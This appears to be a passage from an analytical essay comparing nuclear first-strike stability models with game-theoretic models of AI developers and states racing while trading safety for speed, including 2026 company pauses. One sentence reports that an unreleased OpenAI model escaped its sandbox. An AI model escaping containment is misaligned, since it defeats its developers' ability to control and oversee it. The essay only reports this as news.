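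Part of that improvement comes from the arithmetic. Canavan kept the number of value targets at 1,000, so 100 missiles can't do much damage whoever fires first. Both costs then consist mainly of the damage that the state wanted to inflict and couldn't, so they are nearly equal and their ratio is close to 1. A high index can therefore mean either that retaliation would be terrible or that the war would be small.

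Kent's most controversial finding was that putting nuclear forces on alert can be stabilising, though many people believe it brings war closer. Submarines at sea and bombers ready for take-off are harder to destroy, so the enemy would fare worse if it struck first, and one's own side would fare less badly if it waited. He recommended that both governments treat early alerts as stabilising, though he preferred forces that were safe without an alert.

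The index doesn't account for how each side interprets the other's alert. Suppose that alerting both forces raises each side's critical risk from 0.5 to 0.8, and that each side put the chance of an attack at 0.1 before the alert. If the alert raises that estimate to 0.4, both sides are still well below the critical risk. If it raises the estimate to 0.9, both sides attack, even though the index has improved. Davis thought that leaders in a crisis would be moved more by a feeling that they had to act than by the temptation of an advantage. If he was right, how a frightened leader interprets an alert could matter more than the weapons the alert protects.

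Kent had limited success in persuading officials. In about 1985, a government working group criticised one of his arms control proposals because it "allowed, and even encouraged" the Soviets to make their forces less vulnerable, which Kent had intended. The group removed the statement only after vigorous protest. Some officials, including the head of US Strategic Command, accepted in principle that alerts could be stabilising, but as far as Kent knew, nobody put the idea into practice.

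### Missile defences

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. Its supporters argued that the defences would make the nuclear rivalry more stable. Kent and Randall DeValk began to examine this claim in 1986, before the index existed, by counting how many missile warheads a defence could stop.

In their example, the Soviet Union has 7,000 missile warheads and the United States has 5,000, of which 3,000 are on submarines safely at sea. Each side can stop 3,800 incoming warheads. If the United States strikes first, it has only 1,500 warheads suitable for attacking silos, and the Soviet defence stops all of them. The Soviets retaliate with 7,000 warheads and 3,200 get through. If the Soviets strike first, 1,200 of their silo-killing warheads get through the American defence. The United States is left with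 800 warheads on land and 3,000 at sea, and the Soviet defence can stop all 3,800. Counting only ballistic missiles, the Soviet Union survives a war if it strikes first but not if the United States does. Kent called this conditional survival, and it gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to attack even though the two sides' defences were equal.

Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, extended the index to cover missile defences. They concluded that nationwide defences, deployed by either superpower in competition with the other's missiles, would generally reduce first-strike stability. Stability was lowest in an intermediate range that Kent called a sinkhole, where the United States could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 2,000 to 5,000.

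A simplified symmetric example shows how the sinkhole arises. Suppose each side can aim 3,000 warheads at the other's value if it strikes first, and 2,000 if it strikes second. Suppose also that *N* thousand arriving warheads destroy a fraction 1 − e^(−*N*) of a country's value, a curve of the kind Canavan uses. Assume that the defences protect only value, not weapons, and that *w* is 0.3.

| Warheads each side can stop | C_F | C_S | Index |
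|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 2,000 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Without defences, retaliation would devastate the attacker. If each side can stop 2,000 warheads, its defence can't protect it from a full first strike, because a third of the warheads still get through. But the defence can stop all of a retaliation weakened by a first strike, so the side that strikes first suffers almost no damage. If each side can stop 3,000 warheads, neither can hurt the other, and striking first no longer brings an advantage.

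Kent also found good stability when only one side had a strong defence. That side would suffer little whether it struck first or second, and the undefended side would suffer severely either way, so neither would gain much by striking first. Moving to strong defences on both sides was the difficult part. Because Soviet missiles were better at destroying silos, the United States would have had to build its defences at nearly twice the Soviet rate to avoid the larger danger zone. Both sides would also have needed effective bombers, since missile defences don't stop bombers.

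Kent and Thaler thought a limited defence might be able to handle accidental launches, unauthorised attacks or missiles from a third country without undermining stability between the superpowers. The first phase of the planned American deployment seemed to exceed that level.

Barry O'Neill reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. In *A Measure for Crisis Instability with an Application to Space-Based Antimissile Systems* (1987), he set out criteria that any measure of crisis instability should satisfy, then justified his index by those criteria and a set of axioms from game theory. Kent's ratio has no comparable derivation. O'Neill found that defences tend to harm stability unless they are very large and the side that strikes first has no relative advantage in attacking the other's defences. Kent's calculations do not show the second condition because he represented a defence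 only by the number of warheads it could stop. A space-based system that could stop every missile might still encourage a first strike if the attacker could begin by destroying the satellites.

The result is more convincing because two differently built measures agree, but that agreement did not necessarily change anyone's mind. Kent recalls that when he briefed a senior official of the missile defence programme on his map of stable and unstable combinations, the official said "This is where we want to be" and pointed near the most unstable part.

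### When striking beats peace

The index compares how a country would fare if it struck first with how it would fare if it struck second. It leaves out how the country would fare without a war, which its government also has to consider before attacking.

Kent set the cost of peace at zero, which reduces Ellsberg's formula for the critical risk to C_F/C_S, the same ratio that appears in the index. Each side's ratio is then its critical risk, and the index is the product of the two. In the earlier examples, the critical risks would be 0.86 for the survivable forces and 0.27 for the vulnerable ones.

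But Kent's own cost formula gives a different answer if one applies it to peace. Neither side suffers any damage, so the first term is 0 and the second is *w* × 1. Peace costs *w*, which is 0.3 with Kent's weight, because the enemy remains unharmed. A first strike is then better than peace when:

own damage < *w* × enemy damage

With survivable forces, an attacker suffers damage of 0.80, far above 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.27, so peace is much better than striking first. With vulnerable forces, it suffers damage of 0.30, just above 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, so peace is only slightly better. The critical risk is (0.83 − 0.3)/(0.96 − 0.3), or about 0.80, in the first case and (0.315 − 0.3)/(1.16 − 0.3), or about 0.02, in the second. With vulnerable forces, then, a state would attack if it thought there was even a 2 percent chance that its rival was about to. In the missile defence example where each side can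 stop 2,000 warheads, an attacker suffers no damage, so it would strike even a rival it knew to be peaceful.

The index can mislead badly on this point when a war is limited. Suppose the side that strikes first loses 1 percent of its value and destroys 5 percent of the enemy's. The cost is 0.295 for striking first and 0.347 for striking second, so the index is 0.72, almost as high as for the survivable forces. But striking first has a lower cost than peace, which is 0.3. The critical risk is therefore negative, about −0.1, which means each side would attack even if it saw no risk of being attacked.

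The right cost for peace depends on what *w* represents. If a government cares about destroying its enemy only once a war has begun, Kent's value of zero is reasonable. That assumption probably fits a satisfied power better than an aggressive one. If a government regards its rival's strength as a loss even in peacetime, the cost of peace should be above zero. The choice matters most for preventive attacks, including an attack by the leader in an AI race to keep its lead, because the attacker is motivated by dislike of where peace is heading.

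Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, gives peace an explicit cost. He writes *L* for the weight and divides all costs by 1 + *L*, so that the largest possible cost is 1 and the cost of peace is *L*/(1 + *L*). The division doesn't change which option has the lower cost. He sets *L* to 0.6, which he says corresponds to moderately aggressive states, so the cost of peace is about 0.38.

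In his main example, each side has 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 survivable ones with two warheads each. He then adds warheads to the vulnerable missiles. The ratio of first-strike to second-strike cost begins to fall once there is more than one warhead per vulnerable missile, and at three it is about 0.6. Striking first remains worse than peace until there are about 3.5 warheads per vulnerable missile, even though stability as measured by the ratio declines steadily before then. Beyond that point, each side would prefer striking first to peace and knows that the other would too, so whichever gets the first opportunity attacks.

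Uncertainty about who will strike first can still keep the two sides from starting a confrontation. With five warheads per vulnerable missile, the cost of striking first is 0.33 and the cost of being struck first is 0.74. A state with an even chance of striking first expects a cost of about 0.54, much higher than the 0.38 cost of peace. It should stay out of the confrontation unless its chance of striking first is above 0.88.

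Canavan concluded that the cost of striking second is the wrong basis for a decision, because nobody plans to strike second. He preferred to compare the cost of striking first with the cost of peace. But the second-strike cost is hard to dismiss in his own game. A side that attacks to forestall its rival does so to avoid a cost of 0.74, and Canavan says that this large difference drives the decision. Comparing a first strike with peace shows whether a state would attack a rival it trusted, while comparing it with a second strike shows how much striking first would reduce the state's cost if it were certain of being attacked. Real governments are usually somewhere between trust and certainty, so the critical risk needs all three costs.

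Canavan also used this argument against Powell's finding that a crisis can be completely stable despite a first-strike advantage. Powell assumed that a general nuclear war would be so horrible that a state would rather submit to its rival than start one. Canavan agreed that this would rule out an attack if any war had to be one of extermination. But he thought that a strike limited to military targets could lead to so little harm for the attacker that it would rather strike than submit.

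### How much the weight matters

The value of *w* is a guess about another government's preferences. Canavan admitted that the weighted sum has no firm theoretical basis, since it adds harm to oneself to harm that somebody else escaped. His main defence was that the results are plausible and don't depend too much on *w*.

That defence works for the index. Applying different weights to the survivable and vulnerable forces from the earlier table, with peace costing *w*, gives these results:

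| Weight *w* | Index, survivable | Critical risk, survivable | Index, vulnerable | Critical risk, vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.06 | −0.35 |

The index hardly changes with the weight *w*, and survivable forces always score about ten times as high as vulnerable ones. A rough guess at *w* was therefore good enough for Kent to compare forces. The critical risk, however, can depend heavily on *w*. With vulnerable forces, a state with a weight of 0.1 would tolerate a 22 percent chance of attack, while one with a weight of 0.6 would attack without provocation.

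The same thing happened when Canavan applied his method to American and Soviet (later Russian) force levels, from the SALT II treaty of 1979 down to deep cuts proposed by the National Academy of Sciences. He assumed that one side kept 40 percent of its submarines at sea and the other only 10 percent. With both weights at 0.6, the side with more submarines at sea would have preferred striking first to peace at every force level he considered. The other side, knowing this, would have had to strike first whenever it could. Halving both weights to 0.3 removed the danger at almost every level without changing the weapons. Canavan avoided saying which country each side represented, because nobody knew the countries' real objectives.

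### Sudden vulnerability and more than two states

Kent's calculation takes each side's survivable weapons as known. Schramm's later revision of the index adds a term for weapons that suddenly become vulnerable. A government might worry, for instance, that its rival has secretly found a way to track submarines.

The two earlier examples show how much such a worry matters. Suppose each side has survivable forces but believes there is a 20 percent chance that a first strike by either side would turn out as it does for vulnerable forces. The expected cost of striking first falls from 0.83 to about 0.73, and the expected cost of being struck rises from 0.96 to 1.00. The index drops from 0.75 to 0.53 and the critical risk from 0.80 to 0.61. Both sides become more dangerous because somebody might be able to locate and destroy submarines, even though nobody has done so.

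After the Cold War, analysts also had to consider more than two nuclear powers. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* (Best and Bracken, 1995) extended the idea to all the major nuclear countries in all possible coalitions, and measured their incentives to refrain from a preemptive attack. The number of ways to form two opposing sides grows quickly, from one with two states to 90 with five, if some states can stay out. An arsenal that looks safe against each rival separately may not be safe against several acting together.

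Adding a third state also introduces a difference in strength that mattered less between the superpowers. In Canavan's three-state version, a strong state can devastate a weak one with a small part of its force, while the weak one could retaliate only feebly after an attack. The strong state therefore has an incentive to strike when it can, and the weak state has an incentive to strike before that happens. *Multipolar nuclear stability* (1998) focuses on this distinction between incentives to strike and incentives to preempt, and notes that the effect of additional armed states was still poorly understood. In Canavan's model, the strong state's incentive is greatest when the weak state's arsenal is very small, which would make the first years after a state acquires nuclear weapons especially dangerous.

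The three-state results depend heavily on assumptions about what each state wants to destroy. Canavan's strong state had about 5,000 weapons and used about 45 percent of them against a rival with 300, because the model gave the small nuclear power as many value targets as the large one.

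## AI developers that trade safety for speed

In an ordinary race between AI companies, going first means finishing or releasing a system before the others do, not attacking them. The danger comes from the precautions a company skips to get there first. The formal literature on this trade-off between safety and speed starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

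### A race in which the least careful can win

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

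A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works. After a disaster, every team gets 0. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so *μ* measures how much ability matters compared with carelessness. If *μ* is 0.1, a weak team can beat almost anyone by being reckless, but if *μ* is 10, recklessness rarely changes the winner.

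Suppose team A has a capability of 1.0, team B has 0.6, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know these values. If A chooses safety level *s*, B can overtake A only by choosing a safety level below *s* − 0.4. B would then get at most about *s* − 0.4, compared with 0.5*s* if it lets A win. B therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is 0.8 or less, so A chooses 0.8 and wins, with a 20 percent chance of disaster.

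In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If B's capability were 0.9, A's lead would be 0.1. A would have to cut its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80 percent. B would still lose the race, but the smaller gap would make A much more likely to cause a disaster.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the table, *x* is a team's capability and *Δ* is the gap between the top two teams.

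| Teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*) |
| Only their own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nμ*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] |
| Everyone's | *Δ*/*e* | 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] |

The safety levels stop at 1. The disaster formulas apply while *μ* is low, and the paper gives others for higher values.

The first row comes from comparing the gain and loss from a small cut in safety, *ε*. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting an equally careful rival win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

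If A knew only its own capability of 1.0, it would choose a safety level of 0.67 whether B was at 0.6 or 0.9. The chance of disaster would be 33 percent in both cases. If A also knew B's capability, the chance would be 20 percent with B at 0.6 and 80 percent with B at 0.9. Secrecy makes A less careful when it is far ahead and more careful when it is nearly level.

The formulas give the following average chances of disaster when *μ* is 1.5:

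| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

The race is safest when teams know no team's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity and on *μ*. When each team knows only its own, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, a strong runner-up is enough to make the leading team reckless.

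Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *μ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to their model's case of complete ignorance, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. That no longer describes the leading companies well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, they know roughly where they stand and their leads are small, which is a bad combination in Armstrong and colleagues'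 model.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Research involves more luck than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of the earlier model but let the side that is behind win sometimes. They write about two states, though the mathematics would suit two companies equally well. If *k* is capability minus safety, state 1 wins with probability

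e^(*mk*₁) / [e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)]

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. If *m* is 0, each state is equally likely to win. As *m* grows, the result approaches that of the original model, in which the state with the higher score always wins. To win 88 percent of the time, a state needs a lead of 0.5 in *k* when *m* is 4, but only 0.1 when *m* is 20. The researchers expect decisiveness to be low when developing a technology requires searching through many untested ideas, and high when the technology improves on an existing one.

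They find that decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Two states that know they are equally capable will each choose a safety level of 2/(*m* × enmity), capped at 1. The next table uses an enmity of 1 and compares this case with a known capability lead of 0.7.

| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of disaster, tied | Chance of disaster, lead of 0.7 |
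|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 30% |
| 20 | 90% | 41% |

Revealing capabilities can therefore reduce or increase risk. States compete less when they discover a large gap between them, but they cut precautions to win when they discover they are tied. In a decisive race, discovering a tie is disastrous because a tied state can gain so much from a small cut in precautions. In a less decisive race, discovering a tie does less harm, and the benefit of revealing large gaps outweighs that harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high.

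This qualifies the original paper's warning about openness. It also matters for proposals to let companies or governments inspect each other's progress, because inspections would calm some races and intensify others. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the American government was unsure how close Germany was to a nuclear bomb, and that Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. In that case, better information would have shown a large gap between the two countries.

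They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's. Safety is then a public good, because a side that takes precautions falls behind while both sides benefit from them.

### The first-mover advantage, and a loser who can't hit back

In these models, the first-mover advantage is *s* × *e*, the difference in payoff between winning and having an equally careful rival win. It shrinks as the race becomes more reckless, because winning is worth less when the race is more likely to end in disaster. It also depends on enmity, a preference that, like the weight *w* in Kent's index, is hard to measure from outside.

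A critical risk exists only in a simplified version of the model. Suppose two equally capable teams each choose between complete safety and a shortcut. A team that takes the shortcut always beats a careful team, and two teams that make the same choice have equal chances of winning. Suppose also that enmity is 0.5 and the shortcut causes a disaster 40 percent of the time.

| | B careful | B takes shortcut |
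|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.30, 0.60 |
| **A takes shortcut** | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.45 |

This is a coordination game with a critical risk of 0.5. Changing the danger of the shortcut can turn it into a prisoner's dilemma:

| Chance that the shortcut causes disaster | Critical risk, enmity 0.5 | Critical risk, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None (prisoner's dilemma) | None (prisoner's dilemma) |
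| 40% | 0.50 | None (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The more dangerous the shortcut, the easier it is for both teams to hold back, much as fear of a terrible war can restrain two nuclear powers. But companies can cut safety a little at a time. If two evenly matched teams are equally careful, either one can go from winning half the time to always winning by trimming its precautions slightly, at almost no extra risk. Its rival can then do the same. In the original model, this continues until neither team has any precautions left. So a high critical risk for one large shortcut, such as skipping all testing, is little reassurance if companies can cut the same testing by a day at a time.

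The other large difference from the nuclear case is that the team that loses the AI race can't respond. It has no equivalent of the surviving weapons that make a nuclear first strike dangerous for the attacker. The winner does risk a disaster, but the disaster hurts the loser just as much, so the loser can't use it as a threat.

Two kinds of remedy remain. One is to lower enmity by making losing less painful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. The other is for an outside party, such as a government, to penalize careless winners.

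Real companies get further moves, at least for now. A company that comes second can release its own system a few months later, or respond to a careless rival by becoming careless itself. Some companies have written that possibility into their policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025, on the reasoning that Anthropic would add little to the danger if a rival was already taking the risk.

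A company in a prisoner's dilemma would have no use for such a clause, because it would relax its safeguards whatever its rivals did. The clauses suggest that these companies at least wanted to present their situation as a coordination game. They are also slower than preemption, since they take effect after a rival has acted, not when a company merely suspects that it will. A company that can catch up quickly has less reason to act on a guess. The clauses might even discourage a rival from cutting corners, if it expects others to follow and cancel its lead. But this would be an odd form of retaliation, because it makes the world more dangerous for everyone, including the company that retaliates. It also can't deter what a rival does internally before any release.

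### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work.

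OpenAI had a more pressing reason to slow down earlier in the year. It paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

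These decisions show that not every company moves as fast as it can regardless of the danger, which is consistent with the models. In the models, even a purely selfish team takes some precautions, because a disaster would hurt it too, and a team with a comfortable lead gives up part of that lead to improve safety. Either a selfish or a public-spirited company in the lead could therefore have announced a six-week delay.

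How much Anthropic gave up is also disputed. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the group's model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's other research and development continues while the training run waits. Both could be right, since a product released six weeks late can lose customers even if the research behind it is delayed by only days.

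Lifland estimates that a less publicized commitment would matter more if Anthropic kept to it. The company will not use any model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models until 14 days after training it. If this continued throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

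Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a pause slows a developer down or comes when it would have stopped pretraining anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. The staff transfers make this less likely to be the whole explanation.

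Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, explained why a company worried about AI might still refuse to stop alone. If the company sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome from racing but only a 60 percent chance if somebody else wins, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. Assuming, for illustration, a 95 percent chance of a good outcome if everyone slows down, Ellsberg's formula gives a critical risk of (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.40 − 0.05), or 0.43. The company should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rivals will race is below 43 percent.

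In this calculation, a company fears coming second because it distrusts its rival's competence, even if neither is greedy or hostile. If every company believes it is the most careful, each has this reason to race, although most of them must be wrong.

Amodei's position resembles Dearnaley's description. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he wants Congress to slow the whole industry. His proposed law would let the government block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk, a power Lifland also supports. Blocking a model would penalize a careless winner of the race, which the losers can't do themselves.

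It is less clear whether one company's example can have some of the same effect. Amodei believes it can, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also pushes others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself. The first signs from rivals were mixed. OpenAI published its own call for shared safety standards on the same day as Amodei's essay, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already discussed a coordinated pause with staff in September, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. But Constantin points out that, a day before the essay,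 Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. None of these statements shows that a rival slowed down because Anthropic did.

The delay is also weak evidence about how companies would behave if safety became expensive. In the original model, what matters is how the cost of full safety compares with the gaps between competitors. Suppose there are two companies, each knows where the other stands, enmity is 0.5, and the largest possible lead is 90 days. The formulas then give these results:

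| Time that full safety would cost | *μ* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 30 | 2% |
| 6 weeks | 2.1 | 22% |
| 3 years | 0.08 | 95% |

Competition matters more the longer it takes to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he wrote in his earlier essay, which Gould and Bostock quote, that an extra year or two would be valuable. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, far longer than the American lead over China, and that it probably requires an international agreement. On either view, the time needed is much longer than six weeks, and no company has yet given up that much time.

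## Two countries choosing whether to accelerate

If making AI safe takes longer than the American lead over China, an agreement among American companies won't give them enough time. China would have to hold back too, and each government would want to know whether the other was doing so. Abraham and colleagues reduce this problem to a single choice that each country makes between a baseline and an accelerated programme, without knowing the other's choice.

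### What a country gains by accelerating

The country that develops AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B* from adopting the technology later. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still comes first with probability *x*, which is below 0.5. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which covers dangers such as losing control of the AI, its misuse to make new weapons, and conflict between great powers. One country's average payoffs are then:

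| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay at baseline** | (*A* + *B*)/2 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* |

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. Being first is worth 80 more than being second, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 16. In general, this gain is *g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

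A country that accelerates gains *g* whatever its rival does. If the rival is cautious, accelerating also exposes both countries to *c*. If the rival is accelerating, both are already exposed to *c*, and a second country accelerating adds no further exposure. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will therefore accelerate too, however large *c* is. If it expects its rival to be cautious, it will accelerate when *g* is larger than *c* and hold back when *c* is larger.

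| Outcome for one country | *c* = 10 | *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |
| It stays at baseline alone | 34 | 19 |

When *c* is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and both countries end up with 50 instead of 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the title of Abraham and colleagues' paper. When *c* is 25, the model becomes a coordination game, because a country that trusts its rival to stay at baseline does better by staying there too.

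### The critical risk of acceleration

Abraham and colleagues don't calculate a critical risk, but one follows from their table. Let *p* be the probability that the rival accelerates. Accelerating brings *g* in any case, and it adds the cost *c* only if the rival would have been cautious, which has probability 1 − *p*. A country should therefore accelerate when *g* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which gives:

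critical risk = 1 − *g*/*c*

With *g* at 16 and *c* at 25, the critical risk is 0.36. With *c* at 10, it is negative, as expected in a prisoner's dilemma. Ellsberg's simpler formula gives only 0.22 for the first case because it ignores the difference between accelerating alone (51) and accelerating alongside the rival (35).

| Situation | *g* | *c* | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16 | 25 | 0.36 |
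| Coming first is worth 120 instead of 100 | 20 | 25 | 0.20 |
| Coming second is worth 60 instead of 20 | 8 | 25 | 0.68 |
| A lone cautious country wins 40% of the time | 8 | 25 | 0.68 |
| A lone cautious country wins 10% of the time | 32 | 25 | None (prisoner's dilemma) |
| The shared cost is 50 instead of 25 | 16 | 50 | 0.68 |

Only the ratio of *g* to *c* matters, so a promise to share the benefits of AGI with the loser, if both sides believed it, could increase stability here as much as doubling the expected damage from a reckless race.

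Because *c* is an average loss, a 10 percent chance of losing 250 and a 1 percent chance of losing 2,500 both give a *c* of 25. Someone who puts the chance of losing 250 at 4 percent instead gets a *c* of 10 and concludes that the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement about which game the race resembles may come from disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is.

The two governments may disagree about that too. If Washington puts *c* at 25 and Beijing puts it at 10, Beijing accelerates whatever Washington does. Knowing this, Washington accelerates as well, so its caution doesn't prevent a race, as with Schelling's steady and dangerous players.

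### What verification changes

Suppose the critical risk is 36 percent and the American government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China is accelerating. It therefore accelerates. Now suppose that inspectors would catch 80 percent of accelerated programmes and would never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that China is accelerating falls to 17 percent, and the United States does better to hold back. If inspectors would catch only 44 percent of accelerated programmes, finding nothing would still lower the estimate to about 36 percent.

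The inspections change only what one government believes about the other, not the payoffs. With *c* at 10, this would achieve nothing, because a country that knew its rival was cautious would still prefer 66 to 60. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* dismisses voluntary pause agreements because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That objection is good only if the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

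In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Such talks could lower each side's estimate of *p*, but probably by less than inspections would, because a government could attend them while secretly accelerating.

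### Choosing again every year

In reality, countries choose repeatedly, so in a second version of the model, Abraham and colleagues let them choose in every round until AGI arrives. AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round. In every round without AGI, both countries earn an interim return from the AI they have so far.

If each country sticks to one programme throughout, these returns add to the earlier comparison. Suppose AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each round, so the countries can expect four rounds of interim returns first. With *c* at 10, accelerating alone is worth 6 more than mutual caution. If mutual caution earns 2 more per round, it gains 8 over the four rounds, which is enough to remove the prisoner's dilemma. But interim returns can also favour speed. With *c* at 25, mutual caution is worth 9 more than accelerating alone, but if a lone accelerator earns 3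 more per round, it gains 12 and comes out ahead. This may be the case for a country that can sell its stronger models years before anyone reaches AGI.

Countries can also react to each other. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, both stay at baseline until one of them accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Suppose interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, and *c* is 10. The country that accelerates first gets a one-round head start, which is worth 0.2 × 16, or 3.2, because AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in that round. But it also starts a race that lowers its payoff by 10. Both countries therefore stay at baseline, although they would be in a prisoner's dilemma if they chose only once.

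A "round" here is the time a rival needs to notice cheating and respond. The agreement holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in that time is below *c*/*g*, or 62.5 percent. Besides providing reassurance, faster detection shortens the head start that a country can hope to gain by cheating.

This result depends heavily on the chance of arrival staying fixed. If both countries expect the chance to rise past 62.5 percent in some future round, they know the agreement will collapse in that round. The threat of a later race then no longer deters cheating in the round before, and by the same reasoning the agreement fails in every earlier round. When *c* is 25, this doesn't happen, because a country that trusts its rival has no wish to cheat in any round.

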